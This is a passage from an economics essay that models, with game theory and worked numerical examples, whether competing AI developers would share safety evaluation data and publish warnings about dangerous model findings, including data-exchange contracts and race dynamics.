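The condition for complements is the same. The cross-partial derivative of lab i's profit with respect to x_i and x_j is

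2(2 − γφ)(2φ − γ)/(4 − γ²)²,

and 2 − γφ is always positive here. If more than γ/2 of the data leaks, the rival's work makes lab i more competitive on balance. Lab i then sells more, so it gains more from lowering its own cost further. Below γ/2, contributions are substitutes and spillovers are negative.

For identical products, the threshold is one half. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) found the same figure for two firms whose research lowers each other's costs. The calculation ignores duplication. If both labs' data had diminishing returns, spillovers between equal labs would still turn positive at γ/2, but contributions would become complements only at a higher level of leakage.

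Contributions can be small even when they are complements. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin give formulas for the amount of research that firms do in three cases: they choose it separately, they choose it jointly but still compete for customers, or it is set to maximize the total benefit to firms and customers. The table applies these formulas to an illustrative market in which the price is 2 minus total output, the initial cost per unit of output is 1, and x units of research cost 2x².

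| Share that leaks | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Best for firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.261 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.132 | 0.433 |

The two firms' research efforts are complements when leakage is 0.9 and substitutes when it is 0.2, yet firms that choose separately do less research at 0.9. Greater leakage gives a firm more reason to increase its research when its rival does, but it also means the firm gives away more of what it produces. The best amount of research rises with leakage, so firms fall further short of it.

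At the end of the table where most research leaks, firms that decide together do more research than firms that decide separately, because each takes account of the help it gives the other. They do less at the end where little leaks, because each unit of research then mainly takes customers from the other firm. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum restates this second result, which a reversed inequality had obscured in the original article.

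A pool that strictly required members to upload everything would set φ close to 1. Contributions would then be complements with positive spillovers, even between labs with identical products, unless duplication was severe. But the rule would have to bind both labs. A lab that could choose how much of its own data leaks would choose none, because more leakage would help its rival and so lower its own output.

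### Choosing whether to share

Now suppose the labs have already produced their data and must decide whether to share them. In this example, the products are identical (γ = 1), each lab's cost is 0.4, and receiving the other lab's data lowers that cost by 0.1. The first number in each cell is Lab A's profit.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B keeps its data |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | 0.0544, 0.0544 | 0.0278, 0.0711 |
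| Lab A keeps its data | 0.0711, 0.0278 | 0.04, 0.04 |

Each lab would earn 36% more if both shared than if neither did. But each earns more by keeping its data, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for neither to share. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though the data already exist and cost nothing to send.

Each lab's sharing benefits its rival but makes the rival less willing to share, so the decisions are substitutes. Sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 0.0122 when its rival withholds data and by 0.0167 when its rival shares. The loss is larger in the second case because a lab that has received useful data has more sales to lose.

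If both labs shared, customers would also gain from lower prices and higher output. In this example, their gain is as large as the two labs' combined gain. More generally, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that an exchange between two firms increases the total benefit to firms and customers whenever the firms' initial costs differ by at most γ/6.

### When a lab wants its rival to be safer

The table leaves out the reason for collecting safety data in the first place. A lab may benefit from a safer rival because a serious accident at one developer could bring strict regulation or public hostility for all of them, or harm everyone directly. Suppose that each lab gains an amount B when its own data make its rival safer. There are then three cases:

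- If B is below 0.0122, sharing never pays, and neither lab shares.
- If B is between 0.0122 and 0.0167, a lab gains by sharing only if the other does not. In each equilibrium without random choices, one lab shares and the other keeps its data.
- If B is above 0.0167, each lab does better by sharing whatever the other does, so both share.

In the middle case, the lab that shares would prefer to switch roles with the other. If B is 0.015, for example, the sharing lab gets 0.0428 and the other gets 0.0711. If the second lab also shared, the first would gain 0.0267 and the second would lose only 0.0017, so a small payment would be enough to get both to share.

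When B is above 0.0167, both labs share, which is the efficient outcome for them. Each shares because it cares enough about its rival's safety to accept the lost business, not because of complementarity. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a loosely similar conclusion about two countries deciding whether to speed up AI development. Cooperation between them is more stable when the risks they perceive are greater than the advantage of being first.

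Whether B is likely to be large enough depends on how much the data help the rival's business. The next table repeats the calculation for less similar products and for data with less commercial value. It shows B as a percentage of a lab's profit when neither lab shares.

| Product similarity (γ) | Fall in the rival's cost | Sharing never pays if B is below | Sharing always pays if B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
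| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0122 (31%) | 0.0167 (42%) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0062 (11%) | 0.0076 (13%) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0013 (3.3%) | 0.0014 (3.4%) |

If the data reduce the rival's cost by 25%, from 0.4 to 0.3, a lab must value its rival's safety at around a third of its own profit before it shares anything. If the data reduce the cost by only 2.5%, valuing it at about 3% of profit is enough. A pool could therefore benefit from starting with data of little commercial value, such as records of refusals, and leaving out sets of graded hacking tasks.

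If B is constant, whatever its value, the sharing game cannot have both an equilibrium where the two labs share and one where they both hold back. That pattern, called a stag hunt, requires sharing to become more attractive when the other lab shares. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, associates the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices and the prisoner's dilemma with capability races. Sharing evaluation data could resemble either. It would be more like a stag hunt if a lab benefited from a safer rival mainly when both labs were safe, as in the weakest-link games of the previous section.

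### When competitors would agree to an exchange

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if neither lab can receive data without giving its own. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that two firms exchange all their data if both expect higher profits, and otherwise exchange nothing. Firms with equal amounts of data then always agree to the exchange, because it lowers both firms' costs equally.

The difficulty is with unequal firms. After a full exchange both have the same data, so the firm that started with more loses its lead. Let n_i be the amount of data that firm i has. As before, data lower the cost per unit to a + b/n^β. A lower β means a harder learning task. Under Cournot competition, firm i gains from the exchange exactly when

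(2 − γ)[1/n_i^β − 1/(n_i + n_j)^β] > γ[1/n_j^β − 1/n_i^β].

The left side is the value of more data, and the right side is the value of the lead that firm i gives up. A firm with less data than its rival has no lead to lose, so it always gains. The firm with more data gains only if its rival holds a large enough share of the total. The table shows this minimum share, calculated from Tsoy and Konstantinov's conditions with β = 1.

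| Form of competition | γ = 0.5 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | 33% | 41% |
| Firms choose prices | 35% | 50% |

Firms that choose prices compete more fiercely, so when they sell nearly identical products, the leader agrees to exchange data only if its rival has almost as much. Harder learning tasks make exchange more attractive because additional data remain useful for longer, but the effect can be small. For example, changing β from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 41% in the table to 40%.

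Firms that can exchange part of their data might bargain. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. The smaller firm then shares everything, but the larger firm may share very little. With nearly identical products and β = 1, their approximate formula gives these results:

| Smaller firm's data, relative to the larger firm's | Share of its data that the larger firm gives |
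|---|---|
| 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

A small lab would hand over all its data and get almost nothing back. It would still accept, because the alternative in this model is no exchange. This division is unfortunate for safety because the lab with the least evaluation data may well have the weakest safeguards.

Larger groups have a similar problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov study an agreement that any firm may join, under which members share all their data with one another. A firm always gains by joining a group whose members together have more data than it does, so any firms that stay out are those with the most data. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) suggests, as a subject for future research, that the firms with the most data may also provide most of the benefit to others, and that subsidies might work best if targeted at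 them.

When three or four firms can instead form separate data-sharing groups by invitation, the groups tend to be smaller if the firms' products are more alike. Tsoy and Konstantinov found this by simulating 10,000 markets for each setting, with the firm with the most data proposing first.

All these results also depend on better data expanding the market. In one variation, customers spend a fixed amount on the two products together, so a firm's profit depends only on how its cost compares with its rival's. In that case, the firm with more data never gains from an exchange. AI developers whose customers have fixed budgets would be closer to this case than those whose customers buy more as models improve.

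### A contract that preserves market shares

If full exchange takes away the leader's advantage, the labs could agree to a partial exchange that preserves it. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) presents a contract that does this for any number of firms.

In their model, a firm with N data points has a precision of P(N), which is the probability that a customer who visits the firm buys something. All firms have the same function P, and it rises with N. Customers prefer more precise firms, so firm i attracts the share

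P(N_i)^r/(Σⱼ P(N_j)^r + P₀),

where r measures how sensitive customers are to precision and P₀ represents firms outside the agreement. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision. More data for a rival still take customers away, but each firm also makes more sales to the customers it has.

The contract increases every firm's precision by the same percentage. The firm that starts with the most data receives everyone else's, and each of the others receives just enough to match that firm's percentage increase. The firms' market shares therefore stay the same relative to one another, and their profits all rise by the same percentage.

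For example, suppose P(N) = N/(N + 100), customers have sensitivity r = 1, and there are no outside firms. Lab A has 300 data points and Lab B has 100, so their precisions are 0.75 and 0.5. With all 400 data points, Lab A would reach 0.8, an increase of about 6.7%. Lab B needs about 14 of Lab A's data points to get the same percentage increase, which takes it to 0.533.

| | Lab A's profit | Lab B's profit | Total |
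|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| The contract | 0.48 | 0.213 | 0.693 |
| Full sharing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Lab A would reject full sharing, but both labs gain from the contract. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a division of the data is Pareto-efficient for the firms exactly when at least one firm receives everything. If no firm has all the data, every firm can be given more in a way that makes them all better off. Their contract meets this condition because the largest firm ends up with all the data.

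This efficiency result does not account for payments between firms. In the example, Lab B could pay Lab A 0.1 for full sharing. Lab A would then have 0.5 and Lab B 0.3, so both would do better than under the contract.

A lab might try to gain an advantage by hiding some of its data. Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that each firm sends a copy of its declared data to a trusted central body, which distributes what the contract prescribes. If precision has diminishing returns, the contract is strategyproof, meaning that no firm can gain by declaring less data than it has, whatever the others declare.

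Suppose Lab A, the larger lab in the example, declares only 200 of its 300 data points. It still receives all of Lab B's data and reaches a precision of 0.8. But the central body now treats Lab A as a smaller firm that gains more from the exchange, so it gives Lab B 29 data points instead of 14 to help it keep up. Lab A's profit falls from 0.48 to 0.47.

The researchers estimated possible gains with booking records from the travel website Expedia. They trained models on different amounts of data to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would choose, then used the models' accuracy as the precision function. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. The contract raised profits by 8% to 68%, with larger gains when the prediction task was harder and the firms had similar amounts of data.

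The measured accuracy did not always have diminishing returns, so the theorem about hiding data did not strictly apply. Even so, a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by declaring less data than it had. When two firms did so at the same time, the largest gain was 1.4%. These figures combine real prediction results with the model's assumptions about customers. They do not come from firms that shared data.

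### Whether the contract would hold, and whom it would help

The contract needs enforcement because each lab can gain by breaking it. In the example with Labs A and B, if Lab A receives Lab B's data but withholds its own, Lab A's profit rises from 0.48 to 0.49. If Lab B does the same, its profit rises from 0.213 to 0.222. Without a central body that can withhold data, or a court that can impose damages, the labs are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

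With three or more labs, some might also leave and form a smaller group. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, look for exchanges that no group of firms would want to leave if all the other firms responded by sharing everything with one another. Such an exchange exists when customers always choose the most accurate firm, though it may exclude some firms. It may not exist when less accurate firms also keep some customers.

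Tang and colleagues give an example with three equal firms. Two can exchange data and leave out the third, but the third can then offer all its data to one of the pair for a little in return. The firm that accepts gains a clear lead, and the excluded firm gains some customers instead of none. A group becomes stable if its members divide their combined revenue equally, but such an arrangement between competitors could raise antitrust problems.

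Firms in that model care only about market share, so the result does not carry over directly to the contract, where better data also increase total sales. But the contract can face the same threat. Suppose three labs each have 100 data points and the same precision function as before. Under the contract, each lab receives all the data and earns 0.25. If two labs exclude the third, those two each earn 0.242 when r = 1 but 0.260 when r = 2. So labs would have a reason to break up the pool if customers responded strongly to differences in quality.

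Colin-Mourre and colleagues also treat the amount of data each firm starts with as fixed, and assume that data differ only in quantity. Their theorems therefore cannot show how much labs would test once they had such a contract, or how to compare an attack with a virology question. Estimating the precision function is another practical obstacle, because it requires training many models on different amounts of data.

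The contract's aim also conflicts with much of the purpose of a safety pool. The contract is designed around the firms' profits alone, and it preserves the leader's advantage by limiting what the others learn. Suppose precision in the two-lab example also measured the share of attacks that a lab's safeguards stop. People at risk from Lab B's model would want full sharing, which would give Lab B all 300 of Lab A's data points and raise its figure from 50% to 80%. The contract would give Lab B 14 data points and raise its figure only to 53%.

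## What a shared safety finding tells a rival

A lab can lose business by sharing evaluation data, even when a competitor has no use for the data. Some dangerous tasks are so hard that only an advanced model can do them, so evidence that a model can do them is also evidence that its developer is ahead. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a project to secure critical software because of the capabilities it had seen in an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The announcement alerted defenders that they had flaws to fix, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find those flaws.

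Haotian Ding analyses this cost in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. To separate it from business stealing through the data themselves, Ding assumes that a warning contains no performance figures and nothing technical that a rival could copy.

### Who knows what, and who moves when

Lab A tests its model and privately learns whether the model is dangerous. Lab A also knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has reached a research milestone but Lab B could still catch up. Dangerous findings are more common at advanced labs. The probability that a lab with a dangerous finding is advanced is q.

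1. Lab A learns its test result and the cost k of preparing a report, which includes checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use. This cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C.
2. If Lab A has found a danger, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. It cannot invent a danger, because a warning must include proof.
3. If there is a warning, outside defenders act on it, for example by patching software.
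4. Lab B sees whether there was a warning, but not whether Lab A is advanced. It either keeps to its planned research schedule or accelerates.

A warning gives Lab A a payoff of b − k, where b is the value to Lab A of the defenders' work plus any outside reward. When Lab B accelerates, Lab A loses K_H if Lab A is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if it is not, because an advanced lab has a lead to protect.

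Lab B gains v_H by accelerating if Lab A is advanced and a smaller amount, v_L, if it is not. Accelerating costs c, plus a further h if the danger is real, since rushing is then riskier. After a warning, Lab B therefore gains by accelerating only if it believes that Lab A is advanced with a probability above

u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

A warning gives Lab B a reason to be cautious because it confirms the danger, but it also gives Lab B a reason to hurry because it makes a lead for Lab A more likely. Ding assumes that Lab B would keep to its schedule if it had no news.

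### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

In this invented example, Lab B gains 10 from accelerating if Lab A is advanced and nothing otherwise. Accelerating also takes 3 from its payoff, or 5 if the danger is real, so u = 0.5. The other values are q = 0.7, K_H = 3, K_L = 1, b = 1.8 and C = 6.

Let x be the probability that Lab B accelerates after a warning. An advanced Lab A reports a finding if k is below 1.8 − 3x, and a less advanced Lab A reports it if k is below 1.8 − x. The table covers three values of x.

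| Lab B accelerates after | Advanced labs report | Other labs report | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab | Lab B would prefer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 30% of findings | 30% of findings | 70% | Accelerate |
| 40% of warnings | 10% | 23% | 50% | Do either |
| All warnings | 0% | 13% | 0% | Keep to its schedule |

If Lab B never accelerated, advanced labs would report freely, and Lab B would benefit from responding to their warnings. If it always accelerated, every advanced lab would stay silent, and Lab B would be accelerating to catch up with labs that have no lead. Lab B has no reason to change its behaviour only when it accelerates 40% of the time.

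In general, Lab B never accelerates if q is at most u. If q is higher, it accelerates with probability b/b†, or always if b exceeds b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Here b† is 4.5, and 1.8/4.5 = 0.4. Lab B need not literally decide at random. Ding finds much the same pattern when rivals' costs of accelerating are private and only those with low costs accelerate.

Advanced labs have the most to reveal, and they withhold the most. If preparing a report lowers a lab's payoff by 1, an advanced lab stays silent while a less advanced lab with identical evidence publishes. Advanced labs make 70% of the dangerous findings in the example but issue only half of the warnings. Fear of speeding up rivals also cuts the share of all findings that labs report from 30% to 14%.

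If b is no greater than K_L, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because Lab B would assume that any warning came from an advanced lab and would accelerate in response. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile. Less advanced labs would gain most from warning, so Lab B should expect an unexpected warning to come from one of them. But that argument relies on Lab B reasoning carefully about an event it has never seen.

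### What rewards for reporting do to accident risk

A funder might pay labs to report more. Suppose an accident would cost Lab A 20, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration raises it by 5. The defenders' work is then worth 0.6 to Lab A, and an outside reward of 1.2 brings b to 1.8, as before. In the table, the change in risk is an average over all dangerous findings, including those that labs don't report.

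| Outside reward | Findings reported | Lab B accelerates after | Change in accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 13% of warnings | −0.11 points |
| 0.75 | 10.5% | 30% | −0.16 points |
| 1.2 | 14% | 40% | −0.14 points |
| 2.1 | 21% | 60% | 0 |

A larger reward produces more warnings and also more acceleration after each one. Between the last two rows, the number of warnings rises by half, but the number of accelerations more than doubles. In every row, half of the labs issuing warnings are advanced. A funder that checked only the number and quality of warnings would judge the programme a success.

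Ding proves that warnings always lower accident risk when there is no outside reward. Lab A then gains only by reducing the chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it would stay silent if it expected acceleration to add more risk than the defenders removed. The guarantee depends on both labs facing the same accident. It could fail if a warning protected Lab A's own customers while the acceleration endangered other people.

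A modest reward can still be better than none, because Lab A ignores what its warnings are worth to everyone else. In the example, the best reward is 0.75. The best reward is smaller when an accident would do more harm to Lab A itself, and it can fall to zero.

### Telling defenders but not competitors

In Ding's model, Lab A can also report to defenders confidentially. If this channel is the only one, reaches every defender and never leaks, Lab B learns nothing and does not accelerate. Labs in the example would then report 30% of their findings.

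In the more realistic case, labs can choose between a public warning and a confidential report that reaches fewer defenders. Suppose a confidential report lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, which makes it worth 1.6 to Lab A instead of 1.8. An advanced lab will publish only if the extra 0.2 covers its expected loss from acceleration, which is 3x. Lab B therefore accelerates after only 7% of public warnings, down from 40%. Advanced labs report 27% of their findings, slightly more than half of those confidentially. Other labs report 29%, all publicly. Accident risk falls by 0.66 points, up from 0.14 when labs can only report publicly.

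A pool of evaluation data keeps findings from the public but shows them to competitors, so its confidentiality doesn't protect a lab from its rivals. The pool's operator could pass on a test or a fix without naming the lab that supplied it, but there are only a handful of leading developers, so members might guess which one it was.

Compulsory sharing would stop labs from withholding findings selectively, but it would not stop Lab B from accelerating. If every lab had to upload every finding, Lab B would know that 70% came from advanced labs and would accelerate each time. In the example, acceleration adds 5 points of accident risk and defenders remove 3, so each finding would raise the risk by 2 points. Each finding would lower the risk if defenders could remove more than 5 points. Ding notes that a reporting mandate might also change which tests labs choose to run.

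### Would a rival really speed up?

The result depends on Lab B having a chance to catch up, because news of a lead that looks insurmountable might make it give up. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, describes a patent contest in which the leader publishes results to show its commitment and drive its rival out. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* separates two effects of publishing a cheaper production method: learning how efficient the firm is discourages a competitor, but being able to copy some of the method encourages it.

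Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that drug companies invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival disclosed an early trial there, and more after a weak rival did. If AI developers behaved the same way, a warning from a dominant lab might slow its competitors. The effect may be weaker in AI, though, because a developer that falls behind can release a similar model a few months later, whereas a patent may block a drug company.

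The evidence about AI points more towards pursuit, but it is thin. In a laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company began its attempt on the problem after hearing rumours on September 1 that others had solved two such problems. But OpenAI also gives the improvement of its own model as a reason, and the rumours were not about safety.

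The aftermath of Anthropic's warning is harder to interpret. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting software bugs. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecurity model to rival Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called OpenAI's programme a response to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had been giving selected defenders special access since February, and Ding says public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders access to a model also differs from rushing to build a stronger one.

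### Why restraint can spread when disclosure does not

A lab can also reduce risk by slowing its own research, which leaves more time for safety work before each new level of capability. Its rivals may respond by slowing too. Li Gan models this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

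A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business worth B and has a chance of winning a prize worth 3B. A lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning the prize. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that competing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. At that level, a lab would accept another month's delay only if the delay removed at least 8.3% a month of hazard, a measure of accumulated danger. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, removing 0.25% a month would be enough. That rule would reduce research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthen the period from 18 months to 69, and lower the probability of catastrophe from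 75% to 6%.

A lab that adopts the 0.06% level alone achieves only 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk, even though its rivals slow to 35%. The rivals slow because each now has almost a one-in-two chance of the prize instead of one in three. This raises each rival's expected stake from 2B to nearly 2.5B, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. A head start still improves its odds, but the gain is smaller relative to what it already expects to have. By Gan's formulas, the hazard reduction each rival requires to accept a month's delay falls from 8.3% to about 7.6%.

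When one of N labs slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B. This condition always holds for two labs. With three labs, the prize must exceed 3B. Gan's example is exactly at this threshold, so the other labs respond only if one lab slows a lot. With four labs, the prize must exceed 8B, and if it is smaller, the others speed up.

Restraint can be a strategic complement because one lab's slowing can reduce what the others gain from speed. A warning from an advanced lab increases that gain when the news of its lead outweighs the danger it confirms. In Ding's model, advanced labs then report more when Lab B holds back, but Lab B holds back less when advanced labs report more. Reversing the order of one player's actions, as in the oil-drilling game, does not make this game supermodular, because it flips both relationships and leaves them opposed.

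More openness could still slow a race. In Gan's model, labs that published all their capability research immediately would choose the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead, whereas a safety warning reveals a lead without closing it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can sustain mutual restraint when the risk of disaster is high enough, but this becomes harder if each can hide its progress for a while and build a lead before the other responds. News that a rival is ahead could therefore support an existing agreement to go slowly, even if it would encourage a race when there is no agreement.

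### Whether everyone still gains from a contribution

In Ding's model, spillovers remain positive as long as there are only two labs. Lab B benefits from the defenders' work and, on average, does not lose by using the information in the warning. The signal hurts Lab A, which contributes less as a result.

A third lab can lose from a warning that it neither issued nor acted on. Suppose Lab C competes with Lab B and would lose 20 from the same accident as Lab A. In the worked case, a warning from Lab A lowers accident risk by 3 points, and Lab B's 40% chance of accelerating adds back 2. The net reduction of 1 point is worth 0.2 to Lab C. But if a faster Lab B would take more than 0.5 of business from Lab C, Lab C's expected loss of business is greater than 0.2, and it would have preferred Lab A to stay silent.

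The welfare theorem requires that a lab contributing nothing does not lose when others contribute more, but Lab C does lose. Labs might therefore disagree about whether the equilibrium with the most reporting is the best one. The requirement is more likely to hold for findings that reveal little about progress, such as an attack that also works on last year's models. For those findings, q is likely to be below u, in which case Lab B has no reason to accelerate.

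## Which equilibrium developers would reach

If labs' contributions reinforce one another and each lab gains from the others' data, a best equilibrium exists, but the labs could still end up in a worse one. In Example B, sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 3 if neither of the other labs shares and by 1 if one does, but raises it by 1 if both do. Each lab gets 0 in the equilibrium where none share and 5 in the equilibrium where all share.

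### Learning from a low start

Labs might reach an equilibrium by responding to each other's observed choices. Milgrom and Roberts study a broad class of such behaviour, which they call adaptive dynamics. Roughly, each player eventually chooses only strategies that make sense given what the others have done recently. The class includes players who respond only to the last round and players who respond to an average of all past rounds. In a supermodular game, the strategies of all such players end up between the smallest and the largest equilibrium.

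That determines the outcome in Example A but rules out no outcome in Example B, where the result depends on where the labs start. If they start from no sharing and play best replies, they reach only the smallest equilibrium, so in Example B they stay at "none share". No sharing is the relevant starting point for AI developers, who keep much of their data to themselves.

Sharing may also collapse when some labs already share. Suppose Labs A and B share and Lab C does not. If all three respond at once, A and B stop because each sees only one other lab sharing, while C starts because it sees two. C is then the only lab sharing, so it stops too. Sharing continues only if C starts before A or B stops.

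Sharing recovers slowly when labs base their expectations on a long history. A lab in Example B gains from sharing only if it expects more than 1.5 of the other two labs to share, on average. Suppose Lab A bases this expectation on all past quarters, and nobody shared in the first ten. Labs B and C would then have to share for more than 30 quarters before A joined them. In any of those quarters, B or C could have gained 1 by stopping.

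Labs could settle at a worse equilibrium even if their interests did not conflict. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a firm's managers who all receive the same payoff, the firm's profit. The most profitable plan is an equilibrium, but if there is another, managers who adjust their decisions separately may settle at that one instead.

### When labs are unsure of the payoffs

Example B assumes that every lab knows the exact payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on. In a global game, each player instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two strategies each, even a tiny amount of this uncertainty leaves only one prediction, which is that players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the players are interchangeable, this is the equilibrium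 whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) extended the argument to larger groups. The argument applies to Example B if we add an amount t to each lab's payoff from sharing, perhaps for goodwill from regulators. The original example has t = 0. Suppose that all values of t within a wide range are equally likely beforehand, and that each lab estimates t with a small error of its own.

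1. A lab whose estimate is above 3 shares whatever the others do, and a lab whose estimate is below −1 never shares.
2. Now take a lab whose estimate is exactly 3. Its estimate is equally likely to be the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three. So it is equally likely that 0, 1 or 2 other labs have higher estimates and will share. The lab therefore expects at least one other to share, on average, and expects to gain at least 2 by sharing. Labs with slightly lower estimates will share for the same reason.
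3. More generally, if every lab with an estimate above c shares, a lab at c expects to gain at least c − 1. The cut-off for sharing therefore falls from 3 until it reaches 1.
4. The same reasoning works from below. If every lab with an estimate under c keeps its data, a lab at c expects to gain at most c − 1, so the cut-off for not sharing rises from −1 to 1.

Each lab therefore shares its data if its estimate is above 1 and keeps it if its estimate is below 1. In Example B the estimates are all close to 0, so no lab shares. A quicker way to get this answer is to assume that 0, 1 or 2 other labs are equally likely to share. A lab's gains from sharing in those three cases are −3, −1 and 1, which average −1, so it expects to lose by sharing.

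| Value of t | Equilibria without random choices | Prediction when estimates are slightly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | None share | None share |
| −1 to 1 | None share, all share | None share |
| 1 to 3 | None share, all share | All share |
| Above 3 | All share | All share |

In the second row, all three labs would be better off if they all shared, and no lab would then want to stop. They still do not share, because each worries about what the others will do. Even very small errors can have this effect. A lab with an estimate of 0.5 may be certain that "all share" is an equilibrium and still think that another lab doubts whether the third lab is certain of this.

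The outlook is worse if the benefit requires everyone to take part. Suppose n hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, and each can hunt hares alone instead. By Carlsson and van Damme's rule, a hunter cooperates only if the hares are worth less than 1/n of that hunter's share of the stag. This threshold falls from half a share with two hunters to a tenth with ten.

Carlsson and van Damme find that their rule and three older theories of how players choose between equilibria generally disagree when there are more than two players. But in Example B, all four select "none share". One of the older theories is based on the assumption that each of the other labs is equally likely to share or not, which again gives an expected loss of 1 from sharing. Another is based on how much a lab loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium, which is 3 for "none share" and 1 for "all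 share".

### How much depends on the kind of uncertainty

The prediction is less secure when labs choose how much to share, not just whether to. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) proves that a single outcome remains as the errors shrink, for any number of players and actions, provided the uncertainty concerns one number whose increase makes higher actions more attractive. But which outcome remains can depend on how the errors are distributed. *Essays on Information Economics* (Veiel, 2025) considers uncertainty about the whole payoff table and finds that two-player games with more than two actions do not always have a unique prediction.

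Doubts that all the labs share, such as whether regulators will reward disclosure, are also more dangerous for a pool than each lab's private difficulties. Suppose each lab in Example B knows the payoffs but has a small, independent chance of being unable to share in a given quarter, perhaps because of a legal dispute. A lab that can share will still do so if it expects more than 1.5 of the others to share on average. "Share whenever possible" therefore remains an equilibrium as long as each lab's chance of being unable to share is below 25%. Carlsson and van Damme make the same point about hunters who might each happen to meet a hare.

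Public information can bring the second equilibrium back. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) study investors who have private estimates and also see a public signal. If the public signal is precise enough compared with the private ones, there are again several equilibria. Even when there is only one, public news affects behaviour more than equally accurate private news, because each investor also learns what the others have heard. They cite evidence that advertisers pay extra for the Super Bowl's huge audience when they sell products that people want more if others buy them too. A joint public launch might therefore help a pool more than the same assurances given to each lab in private, and a public quarrel could do more damage than a private one.

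### What an agreement could achieve

Three labs that can talk to one another could agree to leave "none share" together, since all of them would prefer to. An equilibrium is strongly coalition-proof if no group of players can agree on a change that would benefit them and that they would then have reason to carry out. In *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts prove that if strategies are complements and each player's payoff increases with the others' strategies, the largest equilibrium is the only strongly coalition-proof one. They returned to the subject in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities* (1996).

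In Example B, two labs could agree to share without the third, and each would get 1 instead of 0. But each could then get 2 by breaking the agreement, so neither should trust the other to keep it. If all three agree to share, each gets 5, and neither one lab nor two together would gain by breaking the agreement. A lab that broke it alone would get 4, and two that broke it together would get 2 each.

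The theorem guarantees at most the best equilibrium, which in Example C is not the efficient outcome. It also assumes that any group of labs can meet and reach an agreement, which antitrust lawyers may advise against.

Robert Aumann's *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) raises a more basic objection. In Example B, a lab that plans to keep its data gets 4 if the other two share and 0 if they do not, so it has every reason to encourage them by promising to share too. Since a lab would make this promise whatever it intended to do, the others learn nothing from it. The labs' promises are hard to believe because of the same spillovers that make "all share" the best equilibrium.

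Morris and Shin show how this works in a game with two investors who can tell each other their private estimates. Each investor receives an additional payoff δ if the other invests, regardless of its own choice. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and reach the efficient outcome. If δ is positive, there is no such equilibrium, although partly truthful talk may still help.

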